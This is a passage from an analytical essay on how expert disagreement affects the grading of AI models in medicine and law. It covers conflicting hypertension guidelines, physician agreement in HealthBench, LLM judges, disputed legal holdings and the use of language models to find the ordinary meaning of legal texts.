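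The objection is decisive for questions that have a right answer the tester can find out. When 70% of experts favor an answer, its chance of being right may not be 70%, and can be far from it if the experts share a blind spot. Tests that treat the model as one more expert have the same limitation. Omar and colleagues say their test cannot detect errors the model shares with the human experts, and a model that corrected such an error would lose marks.

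Even when no biopsy is available, a patient deciding whether to have surgery would want to know that three specialists in ten would advise against it. A correct report of this split gives the patient accurate information about specialists' opinions, whichever side is right about the lump. A model trained to give only the majority's answer would omit it.

The experts' split is an odd standard even for indeterminate questions, which have no hidden right answer, because it depends on whom the tester recruited. For the ten doctors with rival guidelines in the previous section, the soft label for a borderline patient would be 60–40. Recruiting four more doctors from the smaller school would make it 43–57. A view that few experts hold may also be just as defensible as the popular one. For such questions, a list of acceptable answers, like Guerdan and colleagues' response sets, would be a better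 reference than a count of how many experts prefer each answer.

A tester can separate expert opinion from truth by asking the model for two estimates. For a lump on a scan, these could be the chance that it is cancer, which the tester can check against biopsies, and the share of radiologists who would call it cancer, which the tester can check against a panel's labels. A model might reasonably answer 90% to the first and 30% to the second, but a single score against the panel's labels would count the 90% as a mistake.

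## Medicine: conflicting guidelines and divided physicians

Suppose a 50-year-old woman has an average blood pressure of 134/84. (The numbers are the pressure during and between heartbeats, in millimeters of mercury.) She has no heart disease, diabetes or kidney disease, and her ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is low. After six months of exercise and a better diet, her blood pressure has not changed. She asks an AI model whether she should start medication.

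The American Heart Association (AHA), the American College of Cardiology (ACC) and other societies issued the current American guideline in August 2025. The ACC's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025) defines stage 1 hypertension as a systolic reading of 130–139 or a diastolic reading of 80–89, so she has it. The AHA's *Top Things to Know* recommends medication for lower-risk adults who are still at 130/80 or above after three to six months of lifestyle changes.

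Europe's two main guidelines, from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) in 2024 and the European Society of Hypertension (ESH) in 2023, both set the threshold for hypertension at 140/90. The comparison in *How the Latest Guidelines Are Changing the Diagnostic and Therapeutic Landscape* implies that this woman would not be prescribed medication under either. The ESC still listed its 2024 guideline as current in September 2026. The existing hypertension guidelines will be updated, according to the minutes of a May 2026 ESH meeting (ESH, 2026).

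| Guideline | Her category | Advice for her | Mark for "start medication" | Mark for "continue without it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA/ACC 2025 | Stage 1 hypertension | Medication | Right | Wrong |
| ESC 2024 | Elevated blood pressure | Lifestyle changes only | Wrong | Right |
| ESH 2023 | High-normal | Lifestyle changes only | Wrong | Right |

A model that followed the American guideline perfectly would fail a test based on the European one for patients like her. The most useful answer would explain both positions and ask where she lived, but it would fail either test if the only criterion was "recommends medication" or "advises against medication".

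The guidelines agree more closely about sicker patients. If the woman had already had a heart attack, all three would support medication at 134/84, although the ESC would try three months of lifestyle changes first. A test would therefore understate the conflict if it included only such patients, and overstate it if it included only low-risk patients.

### How the same trials lead to different advice

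Guideline committees usually give each recommendation two grades. In the AHA/ACC system, the class shows how strongly the committee recommends a treatment. Class 1 means doctors should use it, 2a means it is reasonable, 2b means they may consider it, and 3 means it is useless or harmful. The level shows how good the evidence is, from A (several high-quality randomized trials) through B (fewer or weaker trials, or good observational studies) to C (limited data or expert opinion). The ESC uses a similar system. Many other bodies use GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence from high to very low and recommendations as strong or weak.

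According to TCTMD's *New ACC/AHA Hypertension Guidelines Still Urge Early Treatment but With Some Twists*, the advice to medicate lower-risk patients is Class 1, Level B, which means the committee was more confident in the recommendation than in the evidence behind it. Specialists can misreport these grades. A commentary by European kidney specialists on the 2025 AHA/ACC guideline describes medication for these patients as "reasonable", which is the AHA/ACC's wording for the weaker Class 2a. A tester who wrote criteria from the commentary might penalize a model for correctly calling the recommendation Class 1.

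Two committees can accept the same trial results and still disagree about whom to treat. Suppose medication prevents a fifth of heart attacks and strokes. Among 100 people with a ten-year risk of 15%, it would prevent three. Among 100 people with a risk of 4%, it would prevent fewer than one, and all 100 would take pills for years and risk side effects such as dizziness. Trials can measure the benefits and side effects, but each committee has to judge whether the benefits justify the treatment.

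The committees also measure risk differently. The American guideline classes patients as higher-risk from 7.5% on the PREVENT calculator, and the ESC from 10% on SCORE2, so a patient can be higher-risk under one guideline but not the other. They also set different blood pressure targets. *The "Lower Is Better" Debate in Hypertension Management* reports that the ESC aims for a systolic pressure (the first number) of 120–129 in most adults but allows more lenient targets for frail patients, while the AHA/ACC sets a target below 130/80 for nearly everyone. The kidney specialists add that the American guideline encourages doctors to aim below 120, which the ESH advises against.

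Even the labels reflect a choice about how to influence doctors. In ESC's *Key take aways*, a leader of the guideline explains the "elevated" category by saying that people do not become hypertensive overnight. In the terms used earlier, the woman's question is contested. It may also be indeterminate if she doesn't say where she lives, because medicine has no rule that ranks one society's guideline above another's.

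### How HealthBench measures agreement

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, relies on physicians' judgment instead of a particular guideline. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that its 262 physicians came from 60 countries. They wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. GPT-4.1 grades each reply against the criteria, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. A reply that earned 12 of 20 possible points and lost 4 for a dangerous suggestion would score 40%.

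To check GPT-4.1 as the grader for HealthBench, OpenAI had physicians judge whether replies met 34 criteria that several physicians had endorsed. Borgohain and Mariathas report that OpenAI found agreement of 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between GPT-4.1 and physicians.

These percentages probably aren't raw agreement, because physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases and so agreed on 77.5%, which is above the top of the range. The range fits macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that the rarer verdict counts equally. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports macro F1 from 0.569 to 0.730 for the physicians and from 0.572 to 0.706 for the model.

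The raw agreement of 77.5% is also less impressive than it sounds, because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. At that rate, they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.36. GPT-4.1 matched the physicians' low level of agreement.

### Where the physicians' disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one reply judged against one criterion. They used variance decomposition, which divides the variation in a set of scores among its possible sources. They coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0 and treated each judgment as a sum:

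judgment = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + remainder

The physician effect is positive for a lenient physician and negative for a strict one, and the criterion effect is positive for a criterion that replies usually meet. The total variance was 0.1807, of which physicians accounted for 0.0043 (2.4%), criteria for 0.0286 (15.8%) and the remainder for 0.1477 (81.8%). The physician standard deviation is therefore about 0.07, so a physician one standard deviation more lenient than average says "met" about 7 percentage points more often.

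Borgohain and Mariathas interpret these shares using the book *Noise* (2021). In it, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish several kinds of unwanted variation in professional judgment. Level noise is variation in overall strictness. Pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases, as when one physician is strict about emergencies and another about drug doses. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments from day to day. Borgohain and Mariathas equate the physicians' 2.4% with level noise and the 81.8% with pattern and occasion noise together.

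However, the 81.8% overstates the noise because the sum has no term for the case. If one reply clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it, physicians will agree about both, but the difference between the replies is still counted in the remainder.

The split rate gives a rough correction. Two judgments of the same case have a variance of 0.5 if they differ and zero if they match, so a 22.5% split rate means an average variance within cases of 0.1125. Subtracting the physicians' 0.0043 leaves 0.108, or about 60% of the total variance.

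| Source of variation | Share of variance | Is it disagreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Some physicians are stricter overall | 2.4% | Yes (level noise) |
| Some criteria are harder to meet | 15.8% | No |
| Some replies are better than others on the same criterion | About 22% (estimate) | No |
| Physicians respond differently to the same case | About 60% (estimate) | Yes (pattern and occasion noise) |

Even after the correction, nearly all of the disagreement is about particular cases, and very little comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Adjusting for each grader's strictness would therefore do little to reduce disagreement in HealthBench. By contrast, the scores of the psychiatrists in the first section differed in a consistent direction.

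Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for features that predict which cases split physicians. The criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method. Disagreement did not differ significantly between any two medical specialties. A model that predicted disagreement from the wording and length of the criterion and reply had an AUC of 0.58, and one that used numerical representations of the full text had an AUC of 0.485, no better than guessing.

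Physicians disagreed more about middling replies than about clearly good or bad ones. This is partly because Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the same physicians' verdicts, so a reply that nearly all of them passed necessarily had little disagreement. When each case's own verdicts were left out of the quality measure, quality explained 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### What two graders can show

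The strongest predictor of a split was the kind of uncertainty in the user's request, described in the first section. When context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, the odds of a split (its chance divided by the chance of agreement) were 2.55 times those for requests with no uncertainty (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). When the medicine itself was uncertain, the odds were 1.01 times those for requests with no uncertainty (0.82 to 1.25).

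Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases. Over thousands of cases, that is enough to estimate an average split rate, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be chance. But two grades can't show how divided the profession is on any one case. The 13.4% split rate for uncertain medicine would arise if 7% of physicians dissented on every case, or if physicians were evenly divided on 27% of cases and unanimous on the rest. Cases with uncertain medicine could therefore include many more deep divisions than the other cases and still have the same average split rate.

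"No effect" is also too strong for the second result. The confidence interval for the split rate runs from 11% to 16% when the medicine is uncertain, compared with 13.2% when nothing is uncertain. This rules out an effect as large as that of missing context, but not a modest one.

The 2.55 does not prove that missing information caused the extra disagreement, because the groups contain different conversations and may have been graded on different criteria. Across the whole dataset, physicians split most often (30.0%) on criteria about whether a reply sought the context it needed. Such criteria probably matter most when context is missing, and physicians may disagree on them just because they are hard to apply. An experiment could test this by adding the missing facts to some conversations and having several physicians grade both versions. If each physician graded some cases twice, the experiment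 would also measure occasion noise, which Borgohain and Mariathas guess might be 20% to 40% of the remainder.

### A grading tool for clinicians

More detailed instructions might help physicians agree. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, October 2026) presents a grading tool that 23 experts helped to refine. Graders rate how strongly they agree that a reply is satisfactory in each of ten areas, including accuracy, safety and empathy, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They can also mark an area as not applicable.

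Fifteen clinicians tried the tool on 200 AI outputs and 50 replies that physicians had posted on Reddit. The outputs included answers to patients' questions, health videos and letters between doctors. Pairs of clinicians chose the same rating between 30.8% and 53.4% of the time, depending on the task. When the researchers merged the two "agree" ratings into one and the two "disagree" ratings into another, agreement rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%. They conclude that a substantial part of the variation was in the strength of the clinicians' opinions, not their direction.

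Even so, on the task with the lowest agreement, two clinicians gave different kinds of verdict about 40% of the time. The higher agreement figure may also partly reflect generous grading, since two clinicians who each give favorable ratings 90% of the time would agree 82% of the time by chance.

The tool's instructions may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Before scoring, each clinician imagines what an expert would have written and compares the reply with that, so each uses their own reference answer. Eight of the fifteen clinicians were only "somewhat confident" in forming that answer.

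The clinicians also rated the physicians' Reddit replies unfavorably at least 45% of the time in nine of the ten areas. They rated Gemini 2.5 Pro favorably over 90% of the time in nine areas. Cornelisse and colleagues did not intend the Reddit replies as a measure of physicians' ability. A doctor's short reply to a stranger can be sound advice and still lose marks for completeness and empathy, so the AI's higher scores do not show that it gave better medical advice.

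### Language models as medical judges

In medicine, testers often use LLM judges with little checking. Li and colleagues reviewed 49 medical studies that used them. Thirteen studies involved no human experts, and the others involved a median of three. Thirty-six studies did not test the judge for bias. The judge came from the GPT family in 36 studies, and if the model under test is also a GPT, the judge may miss the same errors the model makes.

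Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, tested eight LLM judges against physicians. Their dataset, GRAND-ROUNDS, has 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The table shows how often three of the judges came within one point of the physicians' score on a five-point scale, or within 10% on the other scales. PrecepTron, the researchers' own judge, is a smaller model trained on physicians' scores.

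| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | PrecepTron | Between physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing difficult published cases | 74% | 83% | 87% | 92% | 92% |
| Explaining a diagnosis ("landmark" cases) | 28% | 68% | 30% | 61% | 67% |
| Choosing tests and treatment | 84% | 80% | 71% | 80% | 95% |
| Writing consultation notes | 82% | 78% | 75% | 81% | 77% |
| Diagnosing emergency patients | 91% | 86% | 87% | 91% | 88% |

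No untrained judge matched the physicians on all five tasks, and none was consistently strict or lenient. Of the three, Claude gave the lowest scores on the published cases, averaging 71% against the physicians' 88%, but the highest on the emergency cases. On the landmark cases, Gemini gave an average score of 74% and Claude gave the same answers 57%. A tester who compared two medical AIs using scores from different judges could easily mistake a difference between the judges for a difference between the AIs.

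The measure of agreement is lenient. On the five-point scale, a judge that gave every answer a 4 would agree with any physician who gave a 3, 4 or 5. On the landmark cases, Gemini's weighted kappa was 0.80 and the physicians' was 0.92, although Gemini seems to equal them by this measure. Agreement was also easier for the judges on some answers, because the researchers compared them with the physicians' reconciled or average score but compared physicians with one another individually.

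Buckley and colleagues trained PrecepTron on 2 to 46 cases per task. It outperformed the untrained version of the same model on every task and reproduced the main findings of five published studies. A hospital could use it to apply a panel's standards to thousands of answers, but it also inherits the panel's biases, as the researchers acknowledge. Because PrecepTron learned from physicians' scores in the same collection of studies, its success shows that a model can imitate those physicians but doesn't show that their scores were right.

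A further experiment casts doubt on the scoring criteria. Buckley and colleagues showed GPT-5 only the beginning of each case and had PrecepTron grade its answers. Given 50 tokens or fewer (about 40 words), GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the marks on all four landmark cases, even though the right diagnosis was missing from its list of three possibilities in three of them. The criteria give marks for reasons for and against each diagnosis and for sensible next steps, so a model can score well without diagnosing the patient correctly. Graders who apply such criteria consistently will agree on a score that doesn't measure whether the diagnosis is right.

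### Second opinions from simulated specialists

In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write second opinions on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each case, a model chose up to five medical specialties, wrote an opinion in the role of each specialist, and combined the opinions into a report. The simulated specialists then voted on the report and suggested changes for up to five rounds. The study used 110 of the 300 cases for physicians' ratings and for tuning an LLM judge, which then scored 3,040 reports on the other 190.

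The simulated specialists eventually agreed on 97.8% of the reports. Real specialists seldom agree so readily, and because a single model played every role, the agreement is weak evidence that the reports were right. Reports that passed after one round averaged 2.53 out of 3, compared with 2.44 for those that took three or more. Reports with more flaws may have needed more rounds, so longer discussion may not have made them worse, but there is no sign that it made them better than reports accepted after one round.

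The judge gave high marks for reasoning but much lower ones for the final conclusion, where 62.8% of its scores were 0 or 1 out of 3. Bokov and colleagues infer that models reason well but struggle to turn their reasoning into a sound conclusion. However, the judge was also least reliable on the final conclusion, where its scores differed from physicians' by an average of 1.67 points. Giving every report a 1.5 would have been more accurate, since that score can never be off by more than 1.5 points. The sample of physicians' ratings was small, so the judge's error may be overestimated, but until physicians grade more of these conclusions, we can't tell whether the low scores are due to the models' conclusions or the judge's errors.

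### Guidelines or panels

Some researchers prefer to score answers against guidelines rather than physicians' opinions. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians wrote and weighted its criteria without explaining why some matter more than others. GAPS instead generates criteria automatically from guidelines, with GRADE ratings for the evidence. Anyone who doubts a score can look up the guideline passage behind it, which they couldn't do if the score rested only on a physician's vote.

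Guidelines also change. Until August 2025, American doctors would have advised the woman with a reading of 134/84 to continue without medication, because the 2017 guideline did not recommend it for lower-risk patients like her. A tester who had recorded only a panel's verdict might not know that the reference answer was out of date, whereas one who had recorded the guideline and its year could correct it in minutes.

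In practice, the two approaches often give the same result. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) used a language model to help check the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a related test, against medical guidelines. It excluded 150 that were not about medicine, such as those on formatting. Of the other 985, a guideline supported 881, contradicted 28 and did not mention 67. For the last nine, the guideline noted a lack of evidence or consensus. But a criterion that one guideline supports may still conflict with another. For example, "Recommends medication at 134/84 after six months of lifestyle changes" would count as supported under the American guideline and as contradicted under the ESC's.

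The case for panels is strongest where guidelines are missing or too general. A guideline can set a blood pressure threshold, but it can't cover every patient who has three other illnesses, faints easily and can't afford the pills. It also can't determine whether a reply explained a risk clearly to a frightened person. Expert panels write the guidelines too, so grading against one still relies on expert judgment, but the judgment comes from a larger committee that reviewed the evidence and published its reasons instead of from two or three graders.

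For most medical facts and thresholds, that is a good trade-off, provided that the tester names the guideline, its year and the country. ClinConsensus does some of this by writing its cases and criteria specifically for Chinese practice. If a question names no country, a fair criterion would accept any answer that a current guideline supports and give extra credit for mentioning that others differ. Panels are better reserved for judging communication and the care of unusual patients. They should have more than two physicians per case, so that a tester can distinguish a lone dissenter from a divided profession.

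## Law: what a case decided and what a text means

In England, the United States and other common-law countries, courts must follow the *holdings* of higher courts, meaning the rules of law on which their earlier decisions rested. Judges also make remarks that are not necessary to the decision, called *obiter dicta*. Suppose a judge orders a shop to compensate a customer who slipped on a wet floor, and adds that a customer who had been running would have got nothing. A later court may find the comment about running persuasive, but doesn't have to follow it.

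Judges seldom label their holdings, so lawyers work them out from the facts, the result and the reasons, and often disagree. When a tester asks a model what a case decided, some qualified lawyers will therefore often reject the reference answer used to grade it.

### The snail in the ginger beer

The standard example is *Donoghue v Stevenson*. In 1928 a friend bought May Donoghue a bottle of ginger beer in a Scottish café. Donoghue said that the remains of a snail came out of the opaque bottle and that she fell ill. She had no contract with anyone, because her friend had paid, so she sued the manufacturer, David Stevenson, for negligence. In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided by three votes to two that if her story was true, Stevenson had owed her a duty to take care.

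In 1959 the legal theorist Julius Stone showed that a lawyer can state each fact of Donoghue v Stevenson narrowly or broadly. The snail might stand for any snail, any foreign body or any harmful substance. The bottle might stand for any drink container, any product or any object at all, and Stevenson for a manufacturer, a repairer or anyone who handles an object. Three versions of each of these three facts already give 27 possible rules, and the result fits all of them. Stone concluded that the decision alone doesn't determine which rule is the holding, so later courts have to choose.

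The table shows how three versions would apply to other disputes.

| Version of the holding | Glass in a can of soup | Chemical irritant in underwear | Yacht damaged by escaped young offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of food and drink owe care to consumers | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Makers of any product owe care to consumers who cannot inspect it first | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
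| Everyone owes care to people they can foresee harming | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Judges in the *Donoghue* majority supported all three readings. Lord Macmillan spoke of manufacturers of food and drink. Lord Atkin stated the rule about products, but also a much wider principle that people must take care not to injure their "neighbours". Many lawyers treated this principle as a non-binding remark. Courts applied the case to underwear in 1935 and drew on the wider principle in a case about a yacht in 1970. By then, a reference answer from 1933 could have looked too narrow, although the text of the judgment had not changed.

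A model could lose marks for agreeing with a judge if the grader compared its summary with only one of these versions. A fairer grader would separate errors from choices of breadth. A summary that says the Lords found a snail in the bottle is wrong on any reading, because they assumed Donoghue's story was true and decided only the legal question. For the rule itself, the grader could accept any version that a court has adopted, as with rival medical guidelines. The grader could also ask the model about the underwear and the yacht, and check that its answers fit the rule it stated. This would test the model's understanding of its own summary, but not whether it had chosen the right breadth.

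### Holdings taken from later citations

When American judges cite a case, they often add a short summary in parentheses that begins with "holding". *When Does Pretraining Help?* (2021) used such citations to build CaseHOLD, a set of 53,137 multiple-choice questions. Each question shows the passage in which a later court cited a case, with the summary removed, and offers five possible holdings. The correct answer is the one the later judge wrote, and the other four are summaries of other cases.

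This method is inexpensive, and each reference answer comes from a judge who was using the case to decide a dispute. But judges summarize a case at the level of generality that suits the dispute before them. A court hearing a case about underwear would probably describe *Donoghue* as a decision about products, while a court hearing a case about escaped prisoners would describe it as one about foreseeable harm. CaseHOLD would treat each description as the right answer to the question drawn from that court's opinion.

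The task also never requires a choice between a narrow and a broad statement of the same holding, which is where lawyers disagree, because the wrong answers concern other cases. The model isn't given the earlier judgment, so it can succeed by picking the summary that best fits the later court's passage. If the later judge misdescribed the case, the misdescription becomes the reference answer. These gaps mattered less for CaseHOLD's original purpose, which was to test whether training on legal text helped the much smaller language models of 2021.

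### Rules that a court applied without naming them

French courts sometimes apply an article of the Civil Code without citing it. Article 2274, for instance, presumes that people act in good faith. A court that says a growing rent debt does not prove bad faith has applied the article, but a lawyer who searches for "article 2274" won't find the decision.

In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can detect these implicit citations. They assembled 1,015 pairs, each with a short passage from a judgment and an article it might apply. They kept only pairs that OpenAI's o3 model had accepted, so every wrong match in the set was an error by a strong model. Two annotators with training in French civil law then labeled each pair yes or no. They agreed on 66.6% of the pairs (kappa 0.33), and a third annotator decided the other 339.

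One pair concerned a court that called a copy of a loan agreement only "a beginning of proof in writing", a phrase from article 1361. One annotator said that the court had applied the article. The second said it had not, because consumer loans have their own rules of proof, and the third agreed with the second.

The third annotator rejected 314 of the 339 disputed pairs, or 92.6%. Floro and colleagues report that the third annotator sided with the stricter of the first two annotators on 73.5% of the disputed pairs. Rejecting every disputed pair would have raised that to 75.5%. The published counts imply that the third annotator rejected 74 of the 83 pairs that only the stricter annotator had accepted, and 240 of the 256 that only the other had accepted. The third annotator was therefore stricter than both, and might have rejected some of the 425 pairs that both had accepted, which the third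 annotator never reviewed.

The best system combined four models. The table compares its answers with the final reference answers.

| | Agreed pairs | Disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 676 | 339 |
| Reference answer is no | 251 (37%) | 314 (93%) |
| System wrongly said yes | 21 of 251 (8.4%) | 45 of 314 (14.3%) |
| System wrongly said no | 161 of 425 (37.9%) | 11 of 25 (44.0%) |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 83% |

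Despite the paper's title, the system was more accurate on the disputed pairs, mostly because the reference answer was no for nearly all of them. A system that always said no would have scored 93% on the disputed pairs and 37% on the agreed ones. Floro and colleagues base their claim on the system's wrong yeses, which were more common among the disputed pairs. This comparison is fairer because it covers only pairs whose reference answer is no. But for each of the 45 wrong yeses on disputed pairs, one of the first two experts had also said yes, so some may be defensible readings.

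The choice of expert could also reverse the ranking of models. Floro and colleagues tested ten language models with no training on the task. LLaMA-3.1-8B, which answered yes for only 22% of pairs, was the most accurate of the ten against the final reference answers (65%) and the least accurate against the more generous annotator (47%). Gemma-2-27B, which answered yes for 94%, scored 49% against the reference answers and 69% against that annotator, the highest of the ten on the latter measure. Newer models may do better than these fairly small ones from 2024 and 2025, but their accuracy would still be measured against someone's view of when a court has "applied" a rule.

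Floro and colleagues suggest that the disputed pairs may belong to the open fringe of legal rules that Hart described, though they say their data do not prove it. At least part of the disagreement may have a simpler explanation. The annotators said yes at different rates, which suggests that they set different thresholds for saying yes.

### How judges argue

Researchers also ask experts to label the reasoning in judgments. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (Koref, Held and colleagues, 2025) examines whether Czech judges are as formalistic as scholars often say. A formalistic judge keeps closely to the wording of the rules, and would dismiss an appeal that arrived a day late even if the lawyer had been in the hospital.

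Trained law students marked eight types of argument in 272 decisions of the two Czech supreme courts. The table shows how much they agreed in each half of the project, measured with a version of Krippendorff's alpha for marked passages.

| Argument based on | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier cases | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Legal scholarship | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| History of the law | 0.68 | 0.80 |
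| Principles and values | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Purpose of the law | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Wording of the law | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Place in the legal system | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Practical consequences | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Annotators mostly agreed on arguments that come with a citation, which anyone can spot. They agreed least when they had to decide what a judge was doing, such as whether the judge was weighing consequences or only mentioning them. Koref and colleagues had already used more than 200 pilot decisions to revise their instructions, adding examples and flowcharts, but this helped only a little on the three types of argument where agreement was lowest. They report that most disagreements were reasonable, with good arguments for either label, and attribute the disagreement to the legal concepts themselves.

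An arbiter then picked one of the annotators' labels for each disputed passage. In the resulting data, only 5.7% of arguments rest on the wording of the law, which Koref and colleagues take as evidence against the view that Czech courts are bound to the text. But agreement between the annotators was as low as 0.28 (alpha), so another arbiter might have found noticeably more or fewer such arguments. The annotators agreed better on whether a whole decision was formalistic, with a kappa of 0.65.

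*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) used 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with one opinion for the Court and one dissent that gave the opposite answer to the same yes-or-no question. Three annotators with legal training described each opinion's philosophy on 14 questions, such as whether it followed a law's text or its purpose, and could answer "hard to say". Pairs of annotators agreed 69% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.474. Agreement was above 76% on text versus purpose, but only 51% on whether an opinion favored equal treatment or more equal outcomes.

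Ten language models answered the same questions, and all of them chose "hard to say" more often when the annotators were split. This is useful because it gives the user some warning that experts might disagree.

Zheng and colleagues also gave the models only the facts and the legal question and asked how a justice would answer. On average, the models gave the Court's answer in 91% of cases and the dissent's in 9%. The cases were all public by mid-2025, and Zheng and colleagues think the models mostly remembered the results, so a tester who used the Court's answer as the reference might mistake memory for legal skill. When the models also received a profile of an unnamed justice's philosophy, based on that justice's earlier opinions, they matched justices who wrote for the Court 83% of the time and dissenters 41% of the time. Average accuracy over both groups rose from 50% to 62%.

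The Court's answer is the right reference for what lower courts must now do. It is much weaker evidence of what the law required before the decision, since the dissenting justices read the same materials and reached the opposite conclusion.

### Ordinary meaning

Many American judges begin with a text's *ordinary meaning*. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes this as how the public would understand the words, today or when the law was passed. Judges have traditionally relied on dictionaries and their own sense of the language, and some now consult language models.

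The best-known case concerned a landscaper who had installed an in-ground trampoline. According to Justia's *Circuit Judge Proposes Using AI-Powered LLMs to Interpret Legal Texts*, the landscaper's insurance policy did not define "landscaping", so the trial court asked whether the word's common meaning included installing the trampoline. In 2024, the appeals court ruled for the insurer on another ground. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed, but in a separate opinion, reprinted in EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024), he proposed that judges who care about ordinary meaning should consider whether models such as ChatGPT might help them find it. Because he wrote separately, his proposal is not part of the court's holding.

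Supporters argue that a model trained on huge amounts of text can come closer to the majority's understanding than a judge with a dictionary. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) lists two more of their arguments: models are cheap to consult, and they could make it harder for judges to choose a dictionary because it supports the result they want.

That last benefit depends on the model giving the same answer however the question is worded. Newsom tested part of this in a later case about whether a robber had "physically restrained" a victim. The Decoder's *Ordinary chatbot answers could be an asset in court, judge suggests* reports that Newsom asked GPT, Claude and Gemini for the phrase's meaning ten times each. Their answers consistently described the use of tangible force, through direct contact or a device. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Sequel’ Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024)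 notes that Newsom still recommended models only as a complement to other methods.

Asking a model the same question ten times measures random variation but not the effect of wording. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that when Waldon and colleagues varied the wording, they found that models' judgments were "highly sensitive to subtle prompting variations" and that users could steer them toward a preferred answer. The landscaper's lawyer could ask whether a trampoline can be part of a landscaped yard, and the insurer's lawyer could ask whether people who install trampolines are landscapers. If each got a helpful answer, lawyers would be choosing prompts to suit their case, as they have done with dictionaries. A court could reduce the problem by requiring both sides to agree on several wordings in advance and reporting all the answers.

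Researchers have also compared models' answers with survey responses. In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether objects such as a bus, a bicycle and a skateboard were "vehicles". They ran each prompt 100 times and compared the results with a survey of more than 2,800 English speakers. They argue that the spread of a model's answers is more useful to a court than its single best answer. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) made a similar comparison and concluded that the correlation between models' answers and people's, moderate at best, was too weak for court use.

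A survey is a good reference only if ordinary meaning is whatever most people today would say. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), James Grimmelmann and colleagues criticize the use of models to interpret legal texts, partly because legal interpretation has no outside benchmark for calibrating a model. They are right when lawyers disagree about the goal, such as whether to follow the public's reading or the drafters' purpose. The objection is weaker for a narrow question, such as what share of English speakers would call the trampoline landscaping, because a survey can answer it. *Generative Gap Filling* avoids the difficulty by choosing a task with an agreed goal, which is to work out what term the parties to a contract would have written. It also asks whether lawyers interpret well or just read their own expectations into the text, which is a fair question because nobody has calibrated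 judges' intuitions either.

In *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection, that private interests shape the models. Even a model that matched surveys perfectly could give different answers after its developer retrained it, and a court might never know why.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* objects that a judge who asks a model for a term's ordinary meaning assumes there is one correct answer. In insurance cases this assumption can change the result, because American courts generally read an ambiguous term in the policyholder's favor. If 60% of people thought "landscaping" excluded the trampoline and 40% thought it didn't, a court might well call the word ambiguous and rule for the landscaper. A model that reported only the majority's view would support the insurer's reading. In August 2026, Colorado Lawyer's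 *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* was still examining whether courts can use models to interpret policies.

### Grading legal answers

Having experts grade smaller pieces of an answer can make their grades more consistent. For *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) interviewed four lawyers, who said they check an answer assertion by assertion. The LeMAJ system therefore uses a language model to split an answer into small claims, tags each one as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important point the answer missed. Lawyers can also do the tagging.

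Two legal experts graded 150 answers about contracts, first on five-point scales and then by tagging the claims. With tagging, their agreement on correctness rose from 0.77 to 0.88, but their agreement on relevance barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.54.

The gain on correctness makes sense, because a reviewer can check a single claim against the contract. Some of the gain may come from the change of scale, since under the old method two reviewers who gave an answer a 4 and a 5 would count as disagreeing. The answers were also correct more than 90% of the time, so two reviewers would often agree by chance, as in the study of free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

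Splitting an answer into parts doesn't show which parts are relevant, because that depends on what the client needs. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks about a contract's payment terms. The answer mentions that an order form may set different terms, and the evaluation tags this as irrelevant. A client with such an order form would probably want to know that. The tester could get the reviewers to agree more often by telling them who the client is and what decision the client will use the answer to make.

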